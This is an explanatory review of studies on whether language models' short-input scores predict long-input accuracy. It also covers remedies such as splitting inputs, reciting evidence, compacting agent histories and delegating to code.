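After context extension, the researchers tested the models on HELMET, a collection of tasks such as answering questions, ranking documents and learning from labeled examples. Although the models were nearly the same size and had been trained on the same text, their scores at 32,000 tokens ranged from 29.9 to 56.4, with the worst 47% lower than the best.

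### How much the short scores explained

Bertsch and colleagues measured how well different early results predicted the 32,000-token scores using R², the share of the variation in one set of numbers that a prediction from another set accounts for:

R² = 1 − (average squared prediction error ÷ variance of the scores)

An R² of 0 means the prediction is no better than always guessing the average score, and an R² of 1 means it is perfect. In OlmPool, always guessing the average would give a typical error (the square root of the average squared error) of 6.4 points. The table shows how much each predictor would reduce that error. The typical errors and the last R² were calculated from the published scores.

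| Predictor of the score at 32,000 tokens | R² | Typical error in points |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 16 short benchmarks, before extension | 0.17 | 5.8 |
| Training loss, before extension | 0.29 | 5.4 |
| HELMET at 8,000 tokens, before extension | 0.32 | 5.2 |
| Number of the four design choices present | 0.67 | 3.7 |
| HELMET at 8,000 tokens, after extension | 0.89 | 2.1 |

Scores on the short benchmarks, which covered science questions, common sense, mathematics and programming, barely predicted performance on long inputs. With 26 models, two unrelated sets of scores would produce an R² of 0.15 or more about 5% of the time, so 0.17 is only just distinguishable from no relationship. Even scores on the 8,000-token version of HELMET predicted long-input performance poorly when the models were tested before context extension.

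The same 8,000-token test predicted long-input performance very well when it was run after context extension. The tests run before extension therefore failed mainly at predicting how a model would respond to it. That matters a great deal to a developer, but someone choosing between finished models can test them after extension.

Scores at one length still predict scores at another less well as the gap between the two lengths grows. On the RULER tasks, the finished models' scores at 8,000 tokens explain about 82% of the variation in their scores at 32,000 tokens, while their scores at 4,000 tokens explain about 55%. Both figures exclude one model whose published RULER scores are identical to another's at every length, probably because of a copying error.

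### Why similar models are hard to tell apart

The R² for the short benchmarks is low partly because the models' short scores were very close together before extension, and luck accounted for much of the difference. When Bertsch and colleagues retrained the same design from different random starting values, its short scores moved by up to 58% of the range across all the models, while its long-input scores moved by at most 17% of their range. Such small, noisy differences in short scores can't predict much, even if the underlying ability matters.

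R² also depends on how far apart the long scores are. Suppose the short benchmarks had the same typical error of 5.8 points in a more varied group, whose long scores had a standard deviation of 15 points instead of 6.4. Then R² would be

1 − (5.8² ÷ 15²) = 0.85

The differences would be larger, so the predictions would explain most of them without being any more precise. OlmPool is strong evidence that models with similar short scores can differ greatly on long inputs, but only weak evidence that short scores are uninformative when one model is far better than another.

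### Small design changes that add up

The number of the four design choices a model had predicted its score better than any of the early tests did. This remained true when the researchers predicted each model's score using the other 25 models, where the count gave an R² of 0.61. The count also did better than a formula that gave each choice its own weight.

Most of the choices did little harm by themselves. Starting with shorter inputs or adding sliding windows lowered the score by one or two points on average. QK normalization was the main exception. Removing it from the Olmo design and moving another normalization step raised the score by 6 points.

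Combining these changes could lower scores much more. Sliding windows lowered scores by only 1.1 points in a model without grouped-query attention, but by an average of 9 points in models with it. The lowest-scoring model had sliding windows, grouped-query attention and QK normalization. A developer who tested each change separately could reasonably conclude that all of them were safe.

More long-input training didn't remove the differences. Bertsch and colleagues gave three of the designs up to 50 billion tokens of context extension, and the worst still scored lower than the Llama 3 design did after 1 billion. The gap between designs also persisted in two longer training runs, up to 2 trillion tokens. These models are small by current standards, and most had little training, but the results show that a developer can detect a bad combination with little compute by extending a model's context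 early and testing it on long inputs.

### From 128,000 tokens to a million

*ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a much more varied set of 26 finished models, from small open ones to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The tests cover eight abilities, including retrieval, aggregation, reasoning and understanding code. Most of the questions come at input lengths from 8,000 to a million tokens.

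The researchers calculated two overall scores for each model, one for inputs of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens and one for the full range up to a million. The table shows both scores for eight of the models, with their ranks in brackets.

| Model | Up to 128,000 tokens | Up to a million | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.8 (1) | 68.5 (2) | 12.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.1 (2) | 70.5 (1) | 8.5% |
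| GPT-5.5 | 74.6 (3) | 67.8 (3) | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.7 (4) | 58.2 (8) | 21.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 73.4 (5) | 63.2 (4) | 13.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.9 (10) | 51.8 (11) | 25.8% |
| Qwen3.5-397B without reasoning | 63.1 (16) | 50.6 (12) | 19.8% |
| GLM-4.7 without reasoning | 39.9 (25) | 15.8 (26) | 60.5% |

The average relative drop was 24.3%. Claude Opus 4.6 had the smallest drop and GLM-4.7 the largest.

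The 26 models ranked in nearly the same order at 128,000 tokens as they did near a million. The rank correlation between the two lists is 0.976, where 1 would mean an identical order. Twenty models changed position, but only seven moved by more than one place. Huang and colleagues nevertheless emphasize the changes and conclude that a model's rank at 128,000 tokens doesn't reliably predict its rank near a million.

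Both readings are correct, and the one that matters depends on the models being compared. A user could safely rely on the shorter range to choose between GPT-5.5 and GLM-4.7, but not between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which scored only 0.3 points apart on that range and 5 points apart on the full one. People are more likely to need help with the second kind of choice, since few would seriously consider two models at opposite ends of the list.

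The overlap between the two scores does not seem to explain their high correlation. One of the three parts of each score is the same in both because it comes from questions with fixed lengths. Recalculating the rankings without that part gives almost the same correlation, 0.98. The full-range score also includes the shorter lengths, but they make up only about 12% of its length-dependent part.

A more serious limitation is that the shorter range is still long. The scoring gives more weight to wider gaps between tested lengths, so about 80% of the length-dependent part of the shorter-range score comes from inputs between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. *ATLAS* therefore shows that performance on moderately long inputs predicts performance on very long ones, but it provides much less evidence about whether performance on inputs of two pages or less does too.

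Some of the drops also reflect inputs that were too long for a model's context window. The researchers cut the middle out of these inputs, which could remove the answer. GLM-4.7 scored 30.1 on inputs of 128,000 tokens but 7.0 on inputs of 256,000, and exceeding the window may explain part of that drop.

### One ability can hold up while another fails

An overall score can hide large differences between a model's abilities. GPT-5.2's retrieval score fell from 88.2 on the shorter range to 47.3 on the full range, and its question-answering score fell from 74.9 to 30.5. It still scored 98.0 on learning from examples over the full range.

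Even at the same input length, a model's score on one kind of task was sometimes a poor predictor of its score on another. In *ATLAS*, the rank correlation between retrieval and code understanding on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens was only 0.07, which is indistinguishable from zero. Kimi K2.6 ranked 18th on artificial tasks that test basic operations but 6th on more realistic ones. A good retrieval score on short inputs is therefore weak evidence that a model can work through a long program, because the task differs as well as the length.

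The state-tracking tests in *LEAPS* give the clearest evidence that short-input scores may not predict newer models' accuracy on long inputs. The five commercial models scored too similarly on short inputs to show which would do best on long ones, as with the models in OlmPool.

### Separating ability from loss

The LongScore metric from *100-LongBench* gives a model's loss on longer inputs as a share of its base ability, which is its average score at 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 tokens. Yang and colleagues' results include a good example of why it helps to separate ability from loss. In the table, "Long average" is the average score from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens.

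| Model | Base ability | Long average | Average LongScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 59.1 | 40.7 | −31.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.0 | 36.3 | −17.4% |

For Qwen, the calculation is (40.7 − 59.1) ÷ 59.1, or −31.1%. Qwen is the better choice for these long tasks on average, scoring 40.7 to Llama's 36.3, but it lost a much larger share of its initial score. If it had kept the same share as Llama, its long average would have been about 49. One could correctly predict from Qwen's short score that it would stay ahead, but not by how much.

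Average scores can also hide the length at which one model overtakes another. On a counting task, Qwen2.5-7B did better than Llama 3.1 8B on short inputs and on average, but Llama did better at 128,000 tokens and above. Someone who works mostly with very long files and relied on the average would choose the wrong model. In the published RULER scores, Llama 3.1 70B scored higher than Yi-34B at 4,000 tokens (96.5 to 93.3) but lower at 128,000 (66.6 to 77.3).

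Two models with similar scores on short inputs can score very differently on long ones because of a single setting. Yang and colleagues tested two versions of Llama 3 8B, which has a context window of about 8,000 tokens. One used the model's ordinary rotary encoding, and the other used much slower rotations. The ordinary version had a slightly higher base ability on short inputs, 35.4 against 32.5. At 16,000 tokens, the ordinary version scored 1.5 and the adjusted version scored 25.3.

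LongScore is less reliable when the base score, measured on short inputs, is noisy. Suppose a model's true scores are 50 on short inputs and 40 on long ones, a loss of 20%. If luck raises the measured short score to 53, the loss appears to be about 25%, and the model looks worse at handling length than it is. An unluckily low short score has the opposite effect. These errors could hide a real tendency for stronger models to lose less.

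### Do stronger models lose less?

Some evidence supports that tendency. In an early example, *LongGenBench*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2024) asked models to answer many ordinary test questions in one long response. For school mathematics, each prompt contained 30 or 35 problems to be solved in order. The researchers compared the results with the models' accuracy when answering one question at a time.

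All 11 models lost accuracy in mathematics. The five that scored above 85% on single problems lost an average of 7.5 points, while the other six lost 21. A high starting score therefore predicted a smaller loss, but with large exceptions:

| Model | One problem at a time | Many problems in one response | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 86.2% | 85.0% | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 92.2% | 86.5% | 5.7 |
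| GPT-4o | 91.1% | 75.6% | 15.5 |
| Qwen2-57B | 79.6% | 71.2% | 8.4 |
| ChatGLM4-9B | 79.6% | 68.8% | 10.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 79.6% | 32.5% | 47.1 |

The last three models have the same starting score, but Llama 3 8B lost more than four times as much as either of the others. Across all 11 models, the starting score explains only about a quarter of the variation in how much they lost. Model size may also have affected the result, since larger models in the same family generally lost less.

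These results are more about writing long answers than reading long inputs. When Liu and colleagues gave two of the models the full list of problems but asked for only one answer, the models were almost as accurate as when they were given a single problem. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 74.3%, compared with 75.1% for a single problem, and Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 86.1%, compared with 86.2%. The inputs were also short by current standards.

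The *ATLAS* scores show the same tendency in newer models on much longer inputs. The 13 models with the highest scores up to 128,000 tokens lost an average of about 17% of their score when the range extended to a million tokens, while the other 13 lost an average of about 31%. The models that did well on the shorter range therefore started higher and usually kept a larger share of their score.

General ability may not have been the reason. Many of the stronger models reasoned in writing before they answered, and Huang and colleagues found that models that did this tended to lose less accuracy. The stronger models may also have had larger context windows, so fewer of their inputs would have had the middle cut out. Where longer inputs require more work, compounding errors would produce the same pattern, because a model that makes fewer mistakes per item accumulates fewer overall.

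### Does perplexity forecast long-input results?

Developers often measure a model by how well it predicts text instead of how many questions it gets right. The usual measure is perplexity. If p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, then

perplexity = exp(−average of log p)

Lower perplexity means better prediction. A model that gives equal probability to each of ten digits has a perplexity of 10.

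Perplexity on short texts predicts accuracy on short tasks well, according to the survey by Liu and colleagues. It is less reliable for long inputs because most words are easy to predict from the text just before them. *Short-Context Dominance* (Vakilian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied sequences of 1,000 to 7,000 tokens from long documents. In 75% to 80% of cases, a model needed at most the last 96 tokens to predict the next one about as well as it could from the whole sequence.

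An average over all tokens can therefore hide a serious failure. Suppose one token in 50 depends on distant text, and the probability a model gives the correct token in those positions falls from 50% to 5%. If nothing else changes, perplexity is multiplied by exp(0.02 × log 10), a rise of less than 5%. A perplexity of 8.0 would become about 8.4, even though the model had lost most of its ability to use distant information.

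*Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* (2024) compared three models with long context windows and found that their perplexity didn't match their results on most long-text tasks. Llama 2, with a window of only 4,096 tokens, had about the same perplexity as the long-window models.

*How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* (2026) gives a more striking example with an arithmetic task. It tests position interpolation, which squeezes the positions in a long input into the range that the model saw in training. At 16,384 tokens, this lowered Llama 2 7B's perplexity from over 100 to 15.4. But the model's perplexity on the answer digits was about 16, which is worse than the 10 it would get by guessing among the ten digits at random.

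Perplexity predicts accuracy on long tasks better when the models being compared are closely related. Liu and colleagues describe a comparison of several context-extension methods applied to Llama 2 7B, in which perplexity on long government reports correlated significantly with accuracy on long tasks. *A Controlled Study on Long Context Extension and Generalization in LLMs* (2024) also found a general relationship between perplexity and long-task accuracy for methods that keep full attention, but a less reliable one for methods that approximate attention. One of the approximate methods, LM-Infinite, had good perplexity at 32,000 tokens but failed at retrieval beyond 4,000.

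The OlmPool models were closely related, but their perplexity before context extension only weakly predicted their long-input scores. Bertsch and colleagues measured this perplexity on 11 collections of ordinary text. The best predictor was perplexity on a sample of Wikipedia articles, which had an R² of 0.39 with the later HELMET scores. Chance probably inflated that figure, because it is the highest of 11. Perplexity on samples of academic text and code had an R² of 0.20 or less.

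Perplexity agreed much more closely with the OlmPool models' long-task results when it was measured only on tokens that require distant text. This version, called LongPPL, explains about 65% of the variation in the models' HELMET scores at 32,000 tokens. It measures long-input ability with less compute, but it requires long inputs, so it doesn't predict that ability from short ones.

### Training on longer inputs can change short accuracy

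Training that improves accuracy on long inputs often reduces it on short ones, which makes short-input scores worse predictors of long-input accuracy. In *When Long Helps Short*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025) describe it as an established finding that continued training on long texts harms performance on short tasks, which is why developers usually mix in shorter texts.

Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, looked for this effect from the start of training. They trained small models (20 million to 750 million parameters) on 10 billion tokens from long books. For each model, they cut the books into pieces of a fixed length, from 512 to 32,768 tokens. They kept the total amount of text and the number of training steps the same.

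The models then answered short questions without any supporting documents. At all four model sizes, accuracy rose as the pieces grew to about 2,048 tokens, then fell as they grew further. This pattern disappeared when the researchers kept the length but removed the useful distant text, so the extra length wasn't harmful in itself.

The researchers think a model trained with plenty of useful text in its input learns to look facts up there, storing fewer of them itself. This puts it at a disadvantage when a short question provides nothing to look up. The best training length may also depend on the length of the test questions, so 2,048 tokens isn't necessarily the best length in general. These models were tiny compared with commercial ones and were trained only on books.

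Fine-tuning, a later stage in which a model trains on example requests and answers, may work differently. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model separately on five sets of examples and tested each resulting version on nine short benchmarks. The three versions trained on long examples averaged 57.8% to 58.3%, while the two trained on short examples averaged 53.4% and 57.5%.

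The advantage over the better short set is less than one point, and the sets also differed in content. The four-point gap between the two short sets shows how much content can matter. The school mathematics test may also have used only 64 problems, since all five scores on it are multiples of 1/64. A difference of 6 points would then be just four problems. The results are decent evidence that fine-tuning on long examples doesn't have to harm short accuracy, but weak evidence that it helps.

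Both groups found that training with long or informative inputs made models rely more on the input text. When Uzunoglu and colleagues fine-tuned models with relevant documents, accuracy rose if the test included helpful documents and fell if it included none or included documents that supported a wrong answer. Zheng and colleagues found that training on a mixture of long and short examples reduced this imbalance.

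Some released models show the trade-off. The version of Microsoft's Phi-3 with a 128,000-token window did worse on short tasks than the version with a 4,000-token window, and Uzunoglu and colleagues found the same pattern in two versions of OLMo 3. Someone choosing between the two Phi-3 versions by their scores on short tasks would pick the 4,000-token version, which can't accept long files.

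## Does accuracy recover when a long input is made short?

If a model fails on a long input but solves a short version of the same problem, it had the skill and the length caused the failure. If it also fails on the short version, it probably lacked the skill. Remedies that shorten the input therefore also test why accuracy fell.

These tests have two weaknesses. The shortening step can remove evidence the model needs, so a later failure doesn't prove that the model lacks the skill. Shortening can also do part of the task for the model. For example, a program that picks out the 30 largest numbers in a list has done the hardest part of a NumericBench question before the model reads anything.

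### Reciting the evidence first

Du and colleagues, who had measured large accuracy losses from filler alone, tried a two-step remedy. The model first copies out everything in the long input that is relevant to the question. It then solves the problem from a new prompt containing only the copied text and the question. A user could do the same by pasting the relevant passages into a new chat.

The table shows the percentage of school mathematics problems that Mistral 7B solved with essays as filler.

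| Tokens of filler | 0 | 3,750 | 7,500 | 15,000 | 26,250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solving directly | 70.6 | 49.3 | 43.4 | 41.6 | 35.5 |
| Reciting first | 76.2 | 71.4 | 66.7 | 69.1 | 66.7 |

At the longest length, reciting raised Mistral's accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%. It also helped by 5.6 points when there was no filler to remove, so shortening can't explain the whole gain. It is therefore fairer to compare the losses from filler, which were 35.1 points when Mistral solved the problems directly and 9.5 when it recited first. Reciting removed almost three quarters of the loss, which means Mistral could still do most of these problems but failed on many of them because the input was long.

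The results for GPT-4o are less encouraging, because reciting helped about as much on short inputs as on long ones. Du and colleagues used two sets of RULER questions, in which the model has to find the answer in a collection of documents. Reciting raised scores by up to 4 points. On the harder set, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by about 8 points between 4,000 and 128,000 tokens, both when it answered directly (from 71.2% to 63.2%) and when it recited first (from 73.2% to 65.4%).

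A likely reason is that the model still has to find the evidence in the full input during the first step. That was easy in the mathematics test, where the evidence was in one block at the start. Du and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on accurate retrieval. They left out RULER results for the open models because failed retrieval made those models do worse than when they answered directly. The method also helps little with counting questions, because the model would have to copy out every record in the file.

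### Splitting the input into parts

Another remedy keeps all the data but never shows it to the model at once. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, cut long inputs into parts, had a model answer a question about each part, and had another copy of the model merge the answers. They divide the possible losses into three factors:

share of the ideal score kept = task factor × merging factor × model factor

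The task factor is the share of the ideal score that a perfect merger could achieve from perfect answers about the parts. It is low when the final answer depends on links between parts. The merging factor is the share of that score that the actual merger keeps when given perfect answers. The model factor is the share that remains after mistakes in the answers about the parts. If the three factors were 0.90, 0.95 and 0.80, multiplying them would give about 68% of the ideal score.

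Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum of losses. Xu and colleagues prove that, beyond some length, splitting the input must give a smaller total loss than a single reading if the loss from a single reading grows more than proportionally with length and each part adds no more than a fixed loss. The proof doesn't give that length. A steady error rate per item doesn't meet the first condition, because ten short readings would produce as many errors as one long reading of the same items. A large gain from splitting is therefore evidence that the error rate rises with length.

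Xu and colleagues found such gains both in retrieving the value stored under a given key and in finding, say, the second-smallest number in a long list. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Task and model | One reading, 16,000 tokens | One reading, 128,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens in parts of 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval, Llama 3.1 70B | 100 | 15 | 100 |
| Retrieval, GPT-4o mini | 100 | 60 | 100 |
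| Finding a number, Llama 3.1 70B | 55 | 9 | 57 |
| Finding a number, GPT-4o mini | 54 | 11 | 50 |

Splitting the long lists brought accuracy back to about the level the models reached on 16,000 tokens, but no higher. Length explains the drop between 16,000 and 128,000 tokens, but it doesn't explain why Llama got 45% of the questions wrong on the shorter lists. With splitting, both models also beat the stronger GPT-4o, which scored 33% on the long lists without splitting.

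The size of the parts matters too. Llama scored 57% on the number task with parts of 16,000 tokens, but 47% with parts of 1,000 and 39% with parts of 64,000. Very small parts leave the merger with more than a hundred answers to combine, while very large parts are themselves long inputs, on which the model loses accuracy. On two other tasks, Xu and colleagues found that testing each size on five documents was usually enough to find a nearly optimal one.

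Splitting the input lowered accuracy on a task that required connecting information across the whole text. The models read a script with one character's name hidden and had to identify the character. Llama scored 18% when it read the whole script at once, 7% when the script was split into parts of 16,000 tokens, and 4% with parts of 1,000. Overlapping the parts by 1,000 tokens made no difference. The parts didn't contain enough information, so the low scores don't mean that Llama would have done badly on a short script.

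Sending the model only the passages a search program selects is riskier. This raised Llama's retrieval score from 15% to about 80%, but lowered its score on open questions about books from 56% to 38% with one search method and to 14% with another. Splitting the same books into parts of 16,000 tokens raised the score on those questions from 56% to 63%.

### What each part of a stock file has to report

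Suppose a user splits a file of ten years of closing prices, about 2,500 trading days, into one part per year and then merges the results. The highest price overall is the highest of the ten yearly highs. The number of days above 60 yuan is the sum of the ten yearly counts. Calculating the average price requires each year's sum of closing prices and number of trading days, because the number of trading days varies by year.

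Finding the second-smallest price in a list that has been split up requires the two smallest values from each part. If one part contains 3, 9 and 14 and another contains 5, 8 and 20, their second-smallest values are 9 and 8, but the second-smallest value in the whole list is 5. In Xu and colleagues' system, a separate model called a planner rewrote the instructions to make this kind of change, which worked better than repeating the original question for each part.

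Runs of rising days can cross a boundary. Take two short parts:

- Part A: 58, 57, 59, 60
- Part B: 61, 63, 62, 64

The longest run in part A is two rising days (59 and 60), and the longest in part B is one. But the price also rose from 60 to 61 between the parts, so the longest run overall is four days: 59, 60, 61 and 63. To find it, the merger needs the last price of part A, the first price of part B, and the lengths of the runs next to the boundary:

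run across the boundary = rises at the end of A + 1 + rises at the start of B

The formula applies only if B's first price is higher than A's last. The answer is then the longest of this run and the longest runs inside the two parts. With more than two parts, a run could also cover an entire part, so the merger has to keep track of the outer runs' lengths at each step.

For some questions, the results from separate parts of an input can be combined exactly, but splitting the input helps little. For example, finding the lowest closing price among the 45 days with the highest trading value requires the top 45 days from each part. If the user splits a file of 150 records in half, combining the results still means ranking 90 records.

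### Summarizing as the work goes on

Long inputs also build up gradually as an agent works through a task, because it normally keeps every command and result in its input. Compaction replaces this history with a summary whenever it reaches a set length. In *You don't need long context*, Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026) tested compaction with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on six benchmarks, including fixing software bugs, command-line work and questions that combine several Wikipedia articles. They limited the input to between 8,000 and 48,000 tokens and, after each compaction, restarted the model with the original task and its own summary.

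Accuracy changed by between −3.7 and +5.6 points for Claude and between −3.3 and +4.4 for GPT. Both models lost accuracy at every limit on only one benchmark, the Wikipedia questions, which depend on facts the agent found earlier. Even with a version that summarized after every action, GPT lost only 2 to 3 points on two benchmarks, and Claude lost nothing.

These results are weaker evidence about long histories than the title suggests, because most of the histories were short. On the software bugs, the input in a typical run without compaction peaked at 32,000 tokens for Claude and 18,000 for GPT. GPT's largest gain came with a limit of 48,000 tokens, but more than half of its runs at that limit never needed a summary, so summaries can hardly explain most of the gain.

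Belcak and colleagues estimate that compaction makes these tasks 2.2 to 8.8 times cheaper, but this assumes that providers would pass on the savings from running models with short inputs. At list prices, the strictest limit on the software-bug tasks lowered Claude's bill from $420 to $313 but raised GPT's from $168 to $203.

Belcak and colleagues put long documents in files, let the model search them with standard commands, and compared this with pasting the full text into the prompt. The table shows scores in percent, with the pasted version first.

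| Benchmark | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| LongBench v2, mixed long documents | 68.0 → 67.6 | 70.8 → 72.6 |
| LOONG, sets of reports, legal cases and papers | 70.1 → 79.3 | 79.3 → 82.7 |
| AA-LCR, reasoning across documents | 65.0 → 84.0 | 82.0 → 83.0 |
| RULER, artificial tasks | 62.5 → 95.7 | 65.5 → 96.4 |

The models rarely needed a summary here, so the gains come mainly from searching. Some of the comparisons are also unfair to models given the pasted text. The RULER inputs had 256,000 or 500,000 tokens, too many to fit in Claude Opus 4.5's 200,000-token window. AA-LCR is a better test because its inputs average about 100,000 tokens. But the searching models wrote about 3,000 tokens per question there, compared with fewer than 500 for models given the pasted text, so Claude's 19-point gain could partly come from writing more.

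### What summaries lose

Compaction can also lower accuracy. Belcak and colleagues tested five open models on the software bugs, and all five did worse at the strictest limit. Qwen 3 Coder Next fell from 53.0% to 3.6%, mostly because it wrote so much that it had little room to make progress between summaries. It clearly had the skill to fix many of these bugs, so its failures after shortening don't show that it lacked the skill.

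*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split between models at much higher limits. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did about equally well whether compaction began at 160,000 or 380,000 tokens. The older GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.38 out of 1 on reproducing research papers when compaction began at 160,000 tokens, and about 0.60 when it began at 260,000 or later. These scores come from only two attempts at each of three papers.

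They argue that standard benchmarks make compaction look safer than it is, because an agent can reread its own files to recover what a summary left out. Instructions are harder to recover. One of their tasks had three rules against cheating, such as a ban on using the internet. On average, the first summary left out about one of the three rules, and the tenth left out about two. Their system's summaries also replaced the original instructions, whereas Belcak and colleagues supplied the task again after each summary. In 44 real coding sessions, summaries dropped 6% of users' requests for features but 36% of their instructions about how to work.

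*KVMem* (2026) argues that some loss is unavoidable when a history is summarized. If two different histories produce the same summary, the model can't answer a question from that summary when the answer depends on how the histories differ. For example, "the share peaked at 74 yuan in March" could describe a year with 20 days above 60 yuan or a year with 90. A summary is sure to keep the details needed only if its writer knows which questions will follow.

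Summaries may lower accuracy by distorting how far the work has progressed, as well as by leaving out information. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) compared what agents did near the end of a task when given different versions of its history. They finished in 66.6% of samples with the full history, 44.6% with a 2,000-token summary, and 77.2% with a history cut to the same length but not summarized. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) notes that OpenAI's coding agent Codex displays a warning that repeated compactions can reduce accuracy.

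Summaries can improve small models' accuracy if there is enough time to write them. In *Bud ContextCompact 2.0* (2026), a model with 1.2 billion parameters correctly answered 17.6% of questions about past sessions from the full history and 33.5% after compaction. In a separate test with a 45-minute limit per session, the benefit disappeared because a typical summary took 161 seconds to write.

### Letting a program read the numbers

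Code is the most obvious remedy for numeric files. One line of Python finds the highest of a million prices as reliably as the highest of ten. If accuracy stays level as the file grows, the model and program together handle length well, but the result doesn't show how well the model itself reads a long list. Yen and colleagues banned code from their tracking tasks for this reason.

Some systems that write database queries lose little accuracy on larger tables. *LLM-Symbolic Integration for Robust Temporal Tabular Reasoning* (2025) reports gaps of 1 to 3 points between small and large tables for GPT-4o, and 3 to 6 points for Gemini 1.5 Pro. But in *Same Content, Different Representations*, the query-writing system XiYan fell to 25.0% on long tables. A correct query works on a table of any size, so losses like this come from incorrect queries.

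In *TableRoute*, Wang, Gan and Qi (2026) examined 200 wrong answers at each of three table sizes. For tables too large for the context window, which a program has to read, 52% of the errors came from matching the question to the wrong column or value. This was also the most common error on tables of under 4,000 tokens, at 44%. Neither code nor a shorter input can fix this kind of mistake.

Wang and colleagues also compared using a whole long table with first cutting it down to the relevant part. GPT-4o mini scored 58.1% with whole tables and 54.7% with reduced ones, but at least one of the two methods gave the right answer to 69.1% of the questions. The model got 11% of the questions right only after the reduction and about 14% only with the whole table. Some of these differences would appear between any two attempts at the same questions, but shortening the tables seems to have fixed many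 errors while causing slightly more new ones.

A model can do better on time series questions with both the numbers and a program than with either alone. *Can LLM Coding Agents Reason About Time Series?* (Rechtorík, Dušek and Kasner, 2026) tested two models on multiple-choice questions about features such as patterns and anomalies.

| Model | Numbers in the prompt | Code only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
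| gpt-oss-120b | 65.3% | 70.4% | 78.0% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 63.5% | 56.4% | 68.1% |

Random guessing would give 40.1%. Part of gpt-oss-120b's gain from code may come from hitting the output limit less often, which happened in 27% of its answers from the raw numbers and 4% with code only. With code, the models often chose a suitable statistical test and then misread the result. Qwen scored lower when it had code only, which shows that a model can read numbers fairly well and still lack the separate skill of using a program.

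### Models that call themselves

Code alone isn't enough when each line needs interpretation, as in the *Oolong* questions about the categories of short texts. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) combines code with splitting. The system stores the input as a variable in a Python program and gives the model little more than the input's length. The model then writes code to inspect pieces of the input and send them to other copies of a model, which return their answers to the program.

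The table shows GPT-5's scores on *Oolong* lists of 131,000 tokens and on a harder 32,000-token version that asks for all pairs of entries meeting some condition. Copies of the cheaper GPT-5-mini read the pieces.

| Method | Lists | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Reading directly | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Repeated summaries | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| Code without calls to other models | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| Code with calls to other models | 56.0 | 58.0 |

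The 12-point gain on the lists is about six of 50 questions, which could be luck. The gain on pairs is far too large to be luck, even with only 20 questions. GPT-5 must have been able to judge many of the entries, because code without any calls to other models already raised the score from almost zero to 43.9. Without code, it couldn't compare every entry with every other and write out the resulting list. Summaries didn't help at all, because nearly every entry matters and a summary has to leave some out.

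These scores don't show how much of the gain comes from better reading and how much from better organization. The program keeps track of the pieces, combines the answers and assembles the output, and any of these could account for part of the gain. Of the four scores, only the direct one measures how well GPT-5 reads the whole list by itself.

*Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), a reproduction with other models, found that the method can lower a capable model's accuracy. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2 both scored 100% on a simple retrieval task when they read the input directly, but 85% and 90% respectively with the recursive system. On the harder *Oolong* task, the system raised DeepSeek's score from 0% to 42.1% but lowered Kimi's from 86.6% to 60.0%. Letting the copies make further calls reduced the *Oolong* scores to 33.7% for DeepSeek and 55.0% for Kimi.
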